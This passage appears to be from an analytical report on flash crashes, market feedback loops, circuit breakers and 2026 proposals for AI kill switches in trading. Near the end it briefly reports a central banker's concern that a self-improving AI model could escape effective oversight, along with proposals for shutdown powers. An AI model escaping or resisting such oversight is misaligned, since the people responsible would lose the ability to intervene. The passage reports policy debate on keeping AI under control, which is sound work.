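A limit can even contribute to the collapse, because a market maker that stops bidding protects itself but leaves sellers with one fewer buyer. If many firms stop at about the same time, there may briefly be no buyers. Regulators and researchers have reconstructed a few such episodes from trading records and keep finding the same feedback loops.

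### Selling faster because others are trading

Many execution algorithms sell a fixed share of market volume. Their own sales count towards that volume, and so does any trading that the sales set off. Suppose an algorithm sells 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, while other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves. Fast traders buy the algorithm's contracts and resell each one h times before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. Every resale adds to volume, so

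next sale = 0.09 × [10,000 + (1 + h) × last sale]

If h stays constant, the selling settles at these speeds:

| Resales of each contract (h) | Contracts sold per minute |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 989 |
| 5 | 1,957 |
| 9 | 9,000 |
| 11 | Keeps rising until the order is complete |

The selling grows without limit once the algorithm's share of volume multiplied by (1 + h) reaches 1, where h is the number of resales. This takes just over ten resales at a 9% share and fewer than six at the 15% cap in the pension fund example. Real markets are more complicated, but resales probably increase when traders are nervous and want to hold positions only briefly.

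An algorithm that trades faster when volatility rises, as it can under the Almgren–Chriss formula, may create a similar loop. If its selling makes the price more volatile, the program measures that added volatility and sells even faster.

### Quotes that disappear together

Suppose ten market makers bid for the same number of shares. One stops bidding when the price has fallen 0.2%, another at 0.4%, and so on up to 2%. A seller then sends a series of equal orders. Each order lowers the price by 0.2% if all ten are bidding, 0.4% if five are, and 2% if only one is.

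| Order | Market makers bidding before it | Total price fall after it | Market makers left |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 0.20% | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.42% | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.67% | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.96% | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.29% | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.79% | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.79% | 0 |

Without the limits, seven orders would have lowered the price by 1.4%. The limits double the fall, and more than half of it comes from the last two orders. No buyer would remain for an eighth order. If all ten firms had the same limit of 1%, they would all leave after the fifth order, so having different limits delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

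### Sales that force other sales

Some sales happen because the price has fallen. A stop-loss order sells automatically when the price falls to a level the client chose. A broker or exchange may also sell the holdings of a trader whose collateral has run low.

Banks that sell options can also have to sell a currency as it falls. Suppose a bank has given clients the right to sell it £100 million at $1.24 per pound. When the pound trades at $1.26, the clients may never use that right, and the bank might hedge by selling £30 million. If the pound falls to $1.22, the clients are more likely to use it, and the bank might need to sell another £40 million. Those sales push the pound down further.

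If every €100 million of forced sales triggers another €60 million, an initial sale of €100 million leads to total sales of 100 + 60 + 36 + … = €250 million. The total equals the first sale divided by (1 − n), where n is the branching ratio, here 0.6. At n = 0.9, the total is €1 billion. At 1 or above, the selling ends only when new buyers arrive or nobody is left to sell.

Conventional markets provide three well-documented examples of these loops:

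| Market | Date | Move | Time to the extreme | Recovery |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| US share-index futures | 6 May 2010 | −5.1% | 13 minutes | Complete in 23 minutes |
| Ten-year US Treasury yield | 15 October 2014 | −0.16 percentage points | 6 minutes | Most of it in 5 minutes |
| Sterling against the dollar | 7 October 2016 | −9% | 38 seconds | Most of it in 10 minutes |

### The Flash Crash of May 2010

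The main official account of the first episode is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The CFTC regulates American futures markets. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), one of its commissioners, wrote that markets had been nervous all day, largely because of economic news from Europe.

At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute "without regard to price or time".

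About 5,900 E-minis had traded per minute on average over the three previous days. At that volume, the algorithm would have sold about 530 a minute and taken about two hours and 20 minutes to finish. But because volume had soared, it sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, about five times as fast.

Some of this volume came from fast traders passing contracts on. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined every regular trade in the contract over four days. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders, which trade in huge volumes but hold positions only briefly. On the day of the crash, 5.1 million contracts changed hands, and these accounts made up 29% of trading. Their combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts, so although they could trade with the mutual fund company all afternoon, they could not hold what it was selling.

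By 2:45:28 pm, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then climbed 6.4% in 23 minutes. The pause very likely helped, since it stopped the selling and gave buyers a moment to return. But the low price also attracted buyers, and the two effects are hard to separate because the pause happened only once.

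Individual shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Retail customers' stop-loss orders added to the selling just as buyers became scarce. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. A stop-loss order on a $40 share could have sold it for $16 or less. By 3:08, most securities were back at sensible prices.

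### Who was to blame in 2010?

The seller, asset manager Waddell & Reed, pointed out that its trades made up about 1% of the day's volume and that some 250 firms had traded the contract at the time, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The percentage is a weak defence because volume counts a contract again every time a fast trader resells it. A better comparison is with the number of contracts intermediaries were willing to hold. The 16 fast traders and 179 slower market makers held at most about 6,000 contracts between them, and the order was more than 12 times that size, too large for them to absorb.

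But Waddell & Reed was far from the only seller. Traders building up short positions sold more than 5,000 contracts in many of the minutes when the price was falling, and between 10,000 and 20,000 a minute around the bottom, while Waddell & Reed averaged about 2,600 a minute. Its order probably pushed the price down more than any other single order did.

In 2015, American authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a British futures trader, with spoofing the E-mini market. They alleged that he had placed large sell orders he intended to cancel, which added to the imbalance on the day of the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea does not establish how much the fake orders contributed to the crash. They may have led other traders to lower their bids, while the mutual fund company's real sales used up existing bids. Both could have contributed, and nobody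 has convincingly measured how much each did.

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that fast traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. On the three days before it, fast traders bought 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick than in a second when it did not move. Slower market makers bought about 14 fewer. When the price fell, fast traders tended to sell and the market makers tended to buy. Fast traders were also much more likely to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before it changed. This moves the price a few milliseconds early in a calm market, but in the crash it used up scarce bids before slower sellers could reach them.

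Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders hardly changed how they managed their positions as the price collapsed. A monitor that compared a program with its own normal behaviour would therefore have detected little change. The harm came from the programs' usual behaviour under extreme market conditions. The researchers could not directly estimate what this cost other traders, because the CFTC had ended academics' access to the data.

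### Treasury bonds in October 2014

The US government bond market is among the largest and easiest to trade in the world, yet on 15 October 2014 its prices rose and fell sharply within twelve minutes. Between 9:33 and 9:39 am in New York, a rush to buy drove the yield on the ten-year Treasury bond down from 2.02% to 1.86%. Yields fall when prices rise, and this drop corresponds to a price rise of about 1.4%. By 9:45 the yield was back at 1.99%.

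No news explained the move in the yield. Staff of the U.S. Treasury and four other agencies (2015) found that weak retail sales figures, published an hour earlier, would normally have lowered the yield by only about 0.02 percentage points. The agencies had detailed records from the main trading platforms, so they could study how different firms had changed their quotes.

Proprietary trading firms, which rely heavily on algorithms, offered much smaller quantities but kept their spreads tight. In the futures market, the average spread that day was 1.2 ticks, compared with 1.05 on quiet days. Banks widened their spreads sharply and at times offered almost no bonds for sale. Between 9:30 and 9:45, the total quantity of buy and sell orders in the order book was about a fifth of its average for that time of day.

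Both groups limited their potential losses but made it harder for everyone else to trade. This is the most direct official evidence that firms can reduce market liquidity by protecting themselves. But the market kept working. Prices did not skip any levels, the platforms did not have to cancel trades afterwards, and trading volume reached six to ten times its average.

The proprietary firms deserve much of the credit for that. While the price was rising, they supplied about 80% of the orders at the best three price levels in the bond market itself. But some of their algorithms also bought aggressively as the price rose. The agencies checked whether these purchases were hedges for bonds the firms had just sold as market makers, and found that most of them increased the firms' existing positions instead. Fast traders as a group were therefore supplying liquidity and using it up at the same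 time.

Some firms traded with themselves, perhaps because one of their algorithms placed an order and another took it. During the rise, such trades made up 14.9% of transactions in the ten-year bond, compared with 5.6% on ordinary days. The agencies could not establish whether these trades contributed to the move. They are another reason not to pace an order by volume alone, because a program would count them as real activity.

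Some traders switched off their automatic quotes and traded manually or by phone. This may well have saved them money, but it also removed quotes from a market that was short of them. The agencies did not measure the effect.

The cause of the rush is still unclear. Investors had been closing bets on higher interest rates, but their positions changed only modestly in those 12 minutes. Some market participants suggested that dealers were buying bonds to hedge options, but they had little data to support this. The cause of the turn is almost as unclear. Traders could see only the ten nearest price levels, and the turn coincided with some large sell orders in 30-year futures entering that range. Most of those orders never traded.

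### Sterling just after midnight

On 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% at a time when London and New York were closed. The BIS's *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), by a committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements, reconstructs the fall from one of the main currency platforms and the Chicago futures exchange:

| London time | Dollars per pound | Event |
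|---|---:|---|
| 00:07:03 | 1.26 | Heavy selling starts, but spreads hardly change |
| 00:07:15 | 1.24 | The futures exchange pauses for ten seconds and spreads widen sharply |
| 00:07:34 | 1.20 | Several platforms run out of bids |
| 00:07:41 | 1.15 | Lowest trade on the main platform studied |
| 00:08–00:09 | 1.20–1.22 | Bids return, but only for small amounts |
| About 00:20 | 1.23 | The price settles |

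Trading was orderly for the first eight seconds, when about £252 million traded against the dollar on that one platform and the price fell by less than 1%. Market makers kept quoting during that time, and the market broke down when they stopped.

Automated market makers widened their quotes, then withdrew them when, for example, losses reached a limit or a price feed looked wrong. Some used the futures price to help set their quotes, so the pause in Chicago left them without that price or a place to hedge. The BIS could not separate the effect of the pause from that of the falling price. Market makers also watch each other's quotes, so one firm's withdrawal can lead others to withdraw.

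Firms stayed out of the market for two to 30 minutes. Some systems restarted automatically, but many needed a manager's approval. Approval makes sense after a software fault, but it is less useful when the algorithm is working properly and the market is disorderly, particularly at midnight, when the manager may be asleep. A firm could let its system resume automatically with very small quotes once prices from several sources agree again, and require a manager's approval to return to full size.

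People also contributed to the fall. The staff on duty in Asia had less experience of sterling, lower risk limits, and less knowledge of which algorithms suited the conditions. Some traders may also have held back because they worried about getting into trouble for trading at prices so far from normal. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* concluded that investment banks and other dealers amplified the fall by withdrawing from the market. The BIS found that big banks, proprietary traders and retail brokers all withdrew, with no clear divide by type of firm.

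Much of the selling probably came from option hedging. Data from 12 banks suggest that hedging and client orders, including stop-losses, could have required up to £3.5 billion of sales between the highest and lowest prices. Only a little over £2 billion traded on the two platforms in the ten minutes around the fall. The potential selling levelled off near the lowest prices, which fits the timing of the rebound. But banks have some discretion over when to hedge, so £3.5 billion is an upper estimate, and nobody knows how much they sold in those seconds.

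The trigger is even less certain. The selling began ten seconds before the *Financial Times* published the Brexit article that early commentary blamed for it. The BIS found little or no hard evidence of a typing error or deliberate manipulation, but could not rule out either. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) treats the fall as one in a series of sharp, short moves far larger than changes in economic fundamentals could justify.

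The limits protected the firms that had set them. No major financial institution suffered a material loss, and several market participants attributed this to changes they had made after a similar shock in the Swiss franc in 2015. Clients with stop-loss orders fared worse. Someone who sold £1 million at $1.15 received $50,000 less than someone who sold at $1.20 about 20 seconds later.

### When the exchange closes the position

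In those three markets, people could still switch off a quote or decide when to return. Crypto exchanges have automated much more of the process and can close a customer's position, even a profitable one, without a decision by anyone at the exchange or the customer's firm.

Most crypto derivatives trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that track a price but never expire. A trader puts up collateral worth a fraction of the position. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position. A 10% fall in price would wipe out the collateral, so the exchange might liquidate the position (sell it automatically) after a 9% fall. Some exchanges allow positions of 125 times the collateral, where a 0.8% fall would wipe out the collateral.

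If the price is falling quickly, the exchange may not find a buyer until the position is down 12%. The trader has then lost $1,200 but has only $1,000, so the exchange is $200 short of what it owes the traders on the other side. An insurance fund normally covers the gap. When the fund isn't enough, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which closes some of the winning traders' positions to cover the loss.

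A formula picks the winners who lose their positions. Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging*, the rule of one large exchange, ranks them by

(current price / entry price) × (position size / account value)

Suppose the price has risen to 110 and traders who bet on a fall have run out of collateral. One trader who bet on a rise bought at 100 and has an $11,000 position backed by $11,000 in the account, for a score of 1.1. Another bought at 108 and has a position of the same size backed by only $1,100, for a score of 10.2. The exchange closes the second trader's position first, although that trader has made much less money, because borrowing affects the ranking far more than profit does.

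The argument for letting a formula allocate losses is practical. A traditional clearing house, which guarantees trades between its members, can allocate them by hand and settle disputes in court. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) argues that this often won't work in crypto because customers may hold their own assets, so an exchange may be unable to recover money later and has to restore its solvency at once. Auto-deleveraging also has an advantage over ordinary liquidation because it matches losers with winners directly and doesn't need to find new buyers in a collapsing market.

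When an exchange closes a trader's profitable bet, it can remove a hedge. Suppose a firm owns $10 million of bitcoin and has bet the same amount on a fall, so that price changes roughly cancel out. If the exchange closes that bet and the price drops another 5%, the firm loses $500,000 on its bitcoin. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, an analysis by lawyers, warns that this can lead to the liquidation of the rest of the portfolio. The result is similar when a market maker's stop button cancels a hedge by mistake, but in this case the exchange's system removes the hedge.

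### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, the US government unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese imports. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, and bitcoin fell to 18% below its record high, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026).

Hyperliquid publishes its trading records, so researchers can reconstruct events there in detail. The exchange used auto-deleveraging more than 40 times in about ten minutes, closing positions that Chitra values at $2.1 billion. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) identifies three waves between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC, worth $177 million, $93 million and $387 million. The first mostly affected three relatively speculative tokens (HYPE, PUMP and FARTCOIN), while the third was concentrated in bitcoin, ether and two other large coins. A trader who noticed the first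 wave had at most five minutes to prepare for the third.

The formula may also have closed far more than it needed to. Chitra estimates that about $654 million of the closures, nearly a third of the total, were unnecessary and cost winning traders between $45 million and $52 million in profit. The estimate depends on a comparison with alternative rules that no exchange has tried in a crash of this size. It is still a good reason to test the formula on data from past crashes, because nobody can correct it while it runs.

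*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the branching in its October 2025 data as subcritical, meaning that each forced sale triggered fewer than one more on average. Forced sales therefore amplified the original shock but could not have continued indefinitely on their own. Of the seven cascades the paper examines, this could be measured only for October, because the direct records began in May 2025.

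Watching for warning signs might not have helped much. Before some crashes, prices take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. This signal appeared before five of the seven cascades, but not before the one in October 2025. A sudden announcement can crash a market that seemed stable a minute earlier, which may explain why the signal was missing. That explanation is uncertain, because the signal did appear before an April 2025 crash that also followed tariff news.

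Much less is certain about Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Bloomingbit reports that Binance blamed the trade-war news, congestion on the Ethereum network and market makers' risk controls, and said its core systems had worked normally. The part about market makers is plausible, since they had good reasons to withdraw, but Binance had an obvious interest in blaming someone else. Cryptonewz (2026) reports that Binance also acknowledged two faults on its platform and paid users more than $328 million in compensation. Binance said that about 75% of liquidations happened before its price indices went wrong, so about a quarter happened afterwards.

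Outsiders cannot easily check this because Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) had to infer what happened that day from other data, such as the total size of open positions. The exchange's figures may be right, but supervisors and customers should be able to check them against a public record.

### Smaller quotes or none

None of the episodes before 2025 shows modern AI at fault. The programs that investigators could describe followed simple instructions, such as selling at 9% of trading volume or withdrawing after a set loss. The liquidation rules of October 2025 were also fixed formulas. Some firms probably used learned price forecasts that day, but the cascade could have happened without them.

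The BIS notes that automated market makers often react to stress much as a human trader would, and that prices also jumped and buyers disappeared when people traded by phone. Computers make buyers withdraw faster, and they can apply a formula written months earlier before anyone can consider whether it still makes sense.

Evidence is mixed on whether fast traders supply liquidity in a crisis. In Treasury bonds, they kept quoting through an extreme move. In the Flash Crash, they traded more contracts than on the days before it, but an order many times larger than their usual positions overwhelmed them. In sterling, many left the market altogether. They seem most likely to stay when other traders need them least, which is when the market is busy, their price feeds work, and the imbalance is small enough for them to pass on to others.

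Market makers can also limit the fall in price by shrinking their bids instead of withdrawing them. In the example with ten market makers, suppose each firm halves the size of its bid when it reaches its limit. The same seven orders then lower the price by 1.7% instead of 2.8%, and 60% of the original bids remain. Proprietary firms did something close to this in Treasury bonds. The example suggests that a firm should shrink its quotes in stages and withdraw completely only when it no longer trusts its prices or its software.

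A single firm has little reason to keep bidding after the others have left. In the example, it would have to buy the entire next sell order, which would lower the price by 2%. The firm would take a large loss for the market's benefit, and its risk managers would be right to stop it.

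## What can exchanges and regulators stop that a single firm cannot?

An exchange can spare a market maker that choice by stopping every member at once, so that nobody has to be the last buyer. It also knows which member sent each order, while a firm can identify only its own. Exchanges have five main tools for disorderly markets:

| Tool | Problem it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Price band and pause for one share | A price that jumps because the order book is empty | A steady slide |
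| Market-wide halt | A fall in the whole market | A collapse in a few shares or funds |
| Short pause in a future | A very fast move, often caused by one large order | Selling in related markets |
| Limit on orders per trade | Floods of messages that slow the exchange down | A few very large orders |
| Cancelling trades | Trades at absurd prices | Losses from trades that stand |

The first three are circuit breakers, rules that pause or limit trading after a large price move.

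### How a price band works

American exchanges have used a system called limit up–limit down since 2013. For most of the day, a large company's shares, if priced above $3, cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. The limit for smaller companies is usually 10%.

Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $20.00, so they can trade between $19.00 and $21.00. Bad news then arrives:

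| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:20 | The lowest offer reaches $19.00 and nobody bids that much, so a 15-second clock starts |
| 10:00:35 | Some of the shares offered at $19.00 are still unsold, and trading pauses on every US exchange |
| 10:05:35 | The company's main exchange holds an auction, and trading resumes at $18.40 |
| Afterwards | The new band runs from $17.48 to $19.32 |

If buyers had taken every share offered at $19.00 within the 15 seconds, trading would have continued. The wait helps distinguish a price drop caused by a large order that briefly emptied the book from one caused by news that made the share worth less. The auction then collects orders from everyone and trades them at one price, so a seller doesn't have to accept whichever bid is left.

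The price band does little to stop a gradual fall because it follows the price down, as a firm's price collar does when its reference price is updated often. A share that falls by 0.5% a minute stays only about 1% to 2% below the reference price and never reaches the edge of the band, but after an hour it has lost 26%. A second limit of 10% from the opening price would pause trading after about 21 minutes.

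The market-wide halt uses a fixed reference, the previous day's close of the S&P 500 index. Before 3:25 pm, a fall of 7% stops trading in all American shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Regulators chose these thresholds after the Flash Crash of 2010, which did not reach the old first threshold of a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index.

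Futures exchanges also pause trading when a price moves too far in a very short time, as one did for five seconds during the Flash Crash.

### Limits on messages and cancelled trades

EU law requires exchanges to be able to limit how many orders a member sends for each trade it makes. The standard measure is orders divided by trades, minus one. A market maker that sends 40,000 orders and trades 400 times has a ratio of 99. On a volatile day it might update its quotes three times as often and trade twice as much, which would raise the ratio to 149. If the cap is 120, the market maker has to quote less on the day when other traders most need its quotes. A sensible exchange will therefore set a looser cap for market makers, or relax the cap when markets are volatile.

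Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards. After the 2010 flash crash, American exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before it. This protected people whose stop-loss orders had sold shares for almost nothing, but it was risky for anyone who had bought them. Suppose shares that had traded at $40 collapsed, and a trader bought 1,000 of them at $15 and resold them at $22. The purchase is more than 60% below $40, so the exchange cancels it, but the sale stands. The trader now has to deliver 1,000 shares without owning any. Buying them back at $40 turns an apparent profit of $7,000 into a loss of $18,000.

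A trader who knows that an exchange may cancel trades after a crash may refuse to buy in the next one, when buyers are scarce. Price bands are better because they block trades at absurd prices in advance. If an exchange does need to cancel trades, a published threshold at least lets buyers know which ones are safe from cancellation.

### Too many pauses in August 2015

On 24 August 2015, after steep falls in China, American shares opened sharply lower. In their research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. More than four in five of the pauses were in exchange-traded products, most of them exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF is a fund whose shares trade on an exchange, usually at a price close to the value of what the fund owns.

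Market makers keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings. If an ETF trades for $95 while its holdings are worth $100, a market maker can buy the ETF and sell the holdings. That morning, many of the shares the funds held had not opened or were paused, and the main index future had been paused for the five minutes before the opening. Market makers could not work out what a fund was worth or hedge a purchase, so many stopped bidding. One fund that held equal amounts of each S&P 500 company fell 43%, while the index never fell more than about 5.3%.

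The pauses also slowed the recovery, so a rule meant to stop funds from trading at the wrong price could prolong the mispricing. Suppose an ETF worth $40 reopened at $30 because few buyers took part in the auction, and its new upper limit was $31.50. If buyers pushed it to that limit and each later auction reopened it at the limit, it would need five pauses, lasting more than 25 minutes, before it could trade at $40 again.

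The market-wide halt didn't trigger, although the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 was down 7.8% at its lowest point. The index still used Friday's closing prices for companies that had not opened, so it understated the fall. Exchanges later changed their rules so that other venues wait for the main exchange's reopening auction. The range of prices allowed in that auction now widens in steps if buyers and sellers do not match. These changes should prevent most of the repeated pauses.

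I think the trading pauses were a much better response to a single faulty price than to hundreds of shares falling together for the same reason. An ETF's value depends on the prices of its holdings, so pausing those holdings at different times makes the ETF harder to value.

### Four market-wide halts in March 2020

The 7% threshold first triggered during the pandemic, and it did so four times in eight trading days.

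| Date | Start of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---:|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −5.2% |

On three of the four days when trading halted in March 2020, the index closed below its level at the halt. A lower close doesn't mean the halts failed, because a halt is supposed to give people time to find prices they can trust, and the right price may well have been lower.

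In 2021, a working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts and concluded that the rules had worked as intended and that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The group's members had run or traded through the halts, so they were well informed but hardly neutral. Nobody knows how the index would have behaved on those days without a halt. The SEC made the rules permanent in 2022.

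### Does an approaching halt pull prices towards it?

Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt sell before it starts and so trigger it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, gives the best-known theory of this effect.

The model has two kinds of investor. Optimists value the shares more highly than pessimists do, so they borrow from the pessimists to buy more. While the market is open, optimists can manage the risk by selling a little whenever the price falls. During a halt, nobody can sell, so a large enough fall could wipe out anyone who has borrowed. The optimists therefore have to repay all their debt before trading stops.

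To repay what they borrowed, the optimists sell shares to the pessimists. Suppose optimists would pay 105 for a share and pessimists 90. The price might be 102 while optimists can borrow, but it has to be close to 90 when trading stops. As the threshold gets nearer, a halt becomes more likely and the price moves towards the pessimists' value. Each piece of bad news then lowers the price both because the company is worth less and because a halt is more likely.

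The model therefore predicts lower prices, higher volatility and more frequent halts than the news alone would produce. Volatility rises most when pessimists own a small share of the wealth. They then barely affect the price on a normal day, so it has further to fall when they suddenly determine it.

But the model leaves out most of the reasons for having a halt. Its investors do not panic, mistype orders or run faulty programs, and its market makers never withdraw. It shows that a halt does harm even when everyone behaves sensibly, but not whether that harm outweighs the benefit of stopping a collapse like the one in 2010.

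Critics of trading halts most often cite China, which in January 2016 introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and ended trading for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market hit the first threshold, reopened, and reached the second about two minutes later. Trading was over within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry. The American thresholds are six and seven points apart.

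The working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020, but the four halts that month were a poor test. On 16 March the index passed the threshold almost as soon as it opened, leaving no approach to study. On 9 and 12 March the halts came within about six minutes of the opening. Only 18 March had several hours of trading before the halt, and one day during a pandemic is too little evidence to settle the question. A magnet effect is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary fall, because a market that is down 6% on bad news may reach 7% anyway.

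More evidence exists about pauses in single shares. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, studied Nasdaq order-book data and found that traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause. Pauses tended to break price trends and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and spreads were higher afterwards.

I think the magnet effect is real in principle and probably modest when thresholds are well spaced. It is still a reason not to add many more, because each new threshold creates another deadline for people who have borrowed.

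### Selling that moves to another market

A halt stops trades on the venues it covers, but sellers may still need to sell. In the order book at the start, buyers wanted 25,000 shares. Suppose the bids for 20,000 of those shares were on the main exchange and the bids for the other 5,000 were on a smaller one. If only the main exchange halts trading, someone who urgently needs to sell 10,000 shares will use up every bid on the smaller exchange and still have 5,000 shares left to sell. The price there may then collapse, and other firms' programs may react as if the drop reflected news.

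The same thing happens between related instruments. In March 2020, American index futures could fall by no more than 5% overnight. Once they reached that limit, traders who wanted to sell turned to ETFs, which traded before the official opening and had no such limit. The futures exchange later widened its overnight limit to 7%.

American share exchanges avoid part of this problem because a pause or market-wide halt applies to all of them. The EU relies more on its supervisors. Under its amended rules, an exchange that is important for trading in an instrument must have systems to notify supervisors when it halts. The supervisors coordinate a response and decide whether other venues should stop too. This lets them leave open markets that are working normally, but it takes time. The pound's fall in 2016 reached its lowest point in 38 seconds, far too fast for several national authorities to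 consult each other.

The EU amended MiFID II after the energy crisis of 2022. Under the amended directive, exchanges must be able to halt or constrain trading in an emergency as well as after a large price move. If an exchange fails to act in a disorderly market, supervisors can step in. Member states had to write the changes into national law by 29 September 2025.

In April 2025, ESMA proposed a more detailed standard, RTS 7a. It would require venues with an order book or periodic auctions to use trading halts or price collars, which block trades outside a range. Venues would still need their separate pre-trade collars for mistaken orders. Other kinds of venue could choose another mechanism, because bond venues had objected that their prices often jump for harmless reasons.

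Venues would normally need both a static reference price, which stays fixed for some time, and a dynamic one, which follows recent trades. Together they would catch the slide and the jump in the earlier examples. A venue that wanted to use only one would have to show its supervisor that this was enough to manage volatility.

Each venue would also have to document its method for choosing thresholds and review it at least once a year. The method would account for the instrument's liquidity, price level and volatility, conditions in related markets, and how often the mechanism had triggered in previous years. It would also have to set out when reference prices normally change and give examples of events that justify an extra update.

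ESMA first wanted venues to publish every year how often their circuit breakers triggered. Several respondents objected that detailed figures could damage confidence or help manipulators. ESMA dropped the requirement, and venues would send qualitative information to supervisors instead. This is a pity, since researchers need such records to find out whether prices are drawn toward the level that triggers a halt. Publishing the figures after a year's delay would have dealt with most of the worry about manipulation.

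RTS 7a, the circuit-breaker standard, has no legal force until the European Commission adopts it and the EU publishes it. The EU has published another standard from the same ESMA report, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on volume cap and transparency calculations published in OJ* (2026), but does not appear to have published RTS 7a. The European Commission (2025) has said that it will not adopt certain "non-essential" measures before 1 October 2027. These include some under MiFID II, according to A&O Shearman's *EC letter to AMLA & ESAs on the de-prioritisation*, so a long delay is possible. Until RTS 7a takes effect, venues have to follow the amended law without the new detail.

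### The 2026 proposals for an AI kill switch

Existing circuit breakers respond to price moves, whatever their cause. In 2026, two senior Bank of England officials raised the possibility of intervening because an AI system is faulty. Press reports called both ideas "kill switches", but they concern different things.

The first came on 30 June from the deputy governor Sarah Breeden, who worried in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that AI agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way and make a volatile market worse. She suggested using simulations to explore remedies, including building public policy goals into the agents' objectives and adding a guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, to "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown".

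This was a question for research, and Breeden left open whether such guardrails were needed at all. Press coverage made the switches sound closer to adoption. Seers (2026) listed them among measures under consideration, and Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* put them in its headline. Members of Parliament had criticised the Bank and the FCA in January for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, which may partly explain the interest in the switches.

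Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, published an article on 30 September calling for what Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, labelled an "AI kill switch". Business Matters' *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (2026) reports that he was concerned with the most advanced AI models in general, and with the danger that a self-improving model could escape effective oversight. He wanted rigorous testing before and after release to make sure that people can intervene effectively. According to The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026), he also called for "credible points of intervention" and thought formal regulation was the wrong place to start.

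A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, resembles Bailey's argument about being able to stop or restrain a model more than Breeden's switch, which would stop a market. The bill would require AI companies to be able to throttle their models and would let top federal officials order a shutdown, according to Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026). In August neither this bill nor a broader one had reached a committee vote. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist quoted in the article, knew of no AI company that had publicly carried out anything like a fire drill for a shutdown.

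No authority has published a worked-out design for a market-wide AI switch. There are no thresholds, no list of venues and no rule on who could use it.

### What a switch would have to do

A switch that stops only AI orders needs a way to identify them. European firms must be able to trace each order to an algorithm, but this doesn't show whether the algorithm counts as AI. If the switch covered every program with a machine-learning component, it would stop most of the algorithms at firms like the Dutch traders described at the beginning, and remove much of the market's liquidity. If it covered only AI agents, an ordinary program could keep trading on a faulty price forecast.

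Removing some traders can also make a fall worse. In the earlier example, ten market makers bid for equal amounts and each sell order lowers the price by 0.2%. If the switch turns off six of them because they use AI, the same order lowers the price by 0.5%, and people and ordinary programs can still sell. A switch that stops everyone avoids this problem and needs no definition of AI, but it is a market-wide halt with a new trigger.

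Choosing the trigger is the hardest part. A price threshold is easy to measure, but exchanges already have those. A trigger based on "faulty AI" would require a diagnosis, and investigators needed almost five months to report on the Flash Crash, even with the trading records. An official who has to decide within a minute will not know whether prices are falling because of a faulty model or bad news. Software could detect signs such as a sudden rise in cancelled orders or many firms selling in the same pattern, but those signs would also appear when investors had a good reason to sell.

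An official would, and should, be more cautious than a trading firm about stopping trading, because a needless market-wide stop affects everyone who has to sell, hedge or raise cash, while a needless stop at one firm affects only that firm and its clients. The authority would also need someone on duty at midnight with clear power to act.

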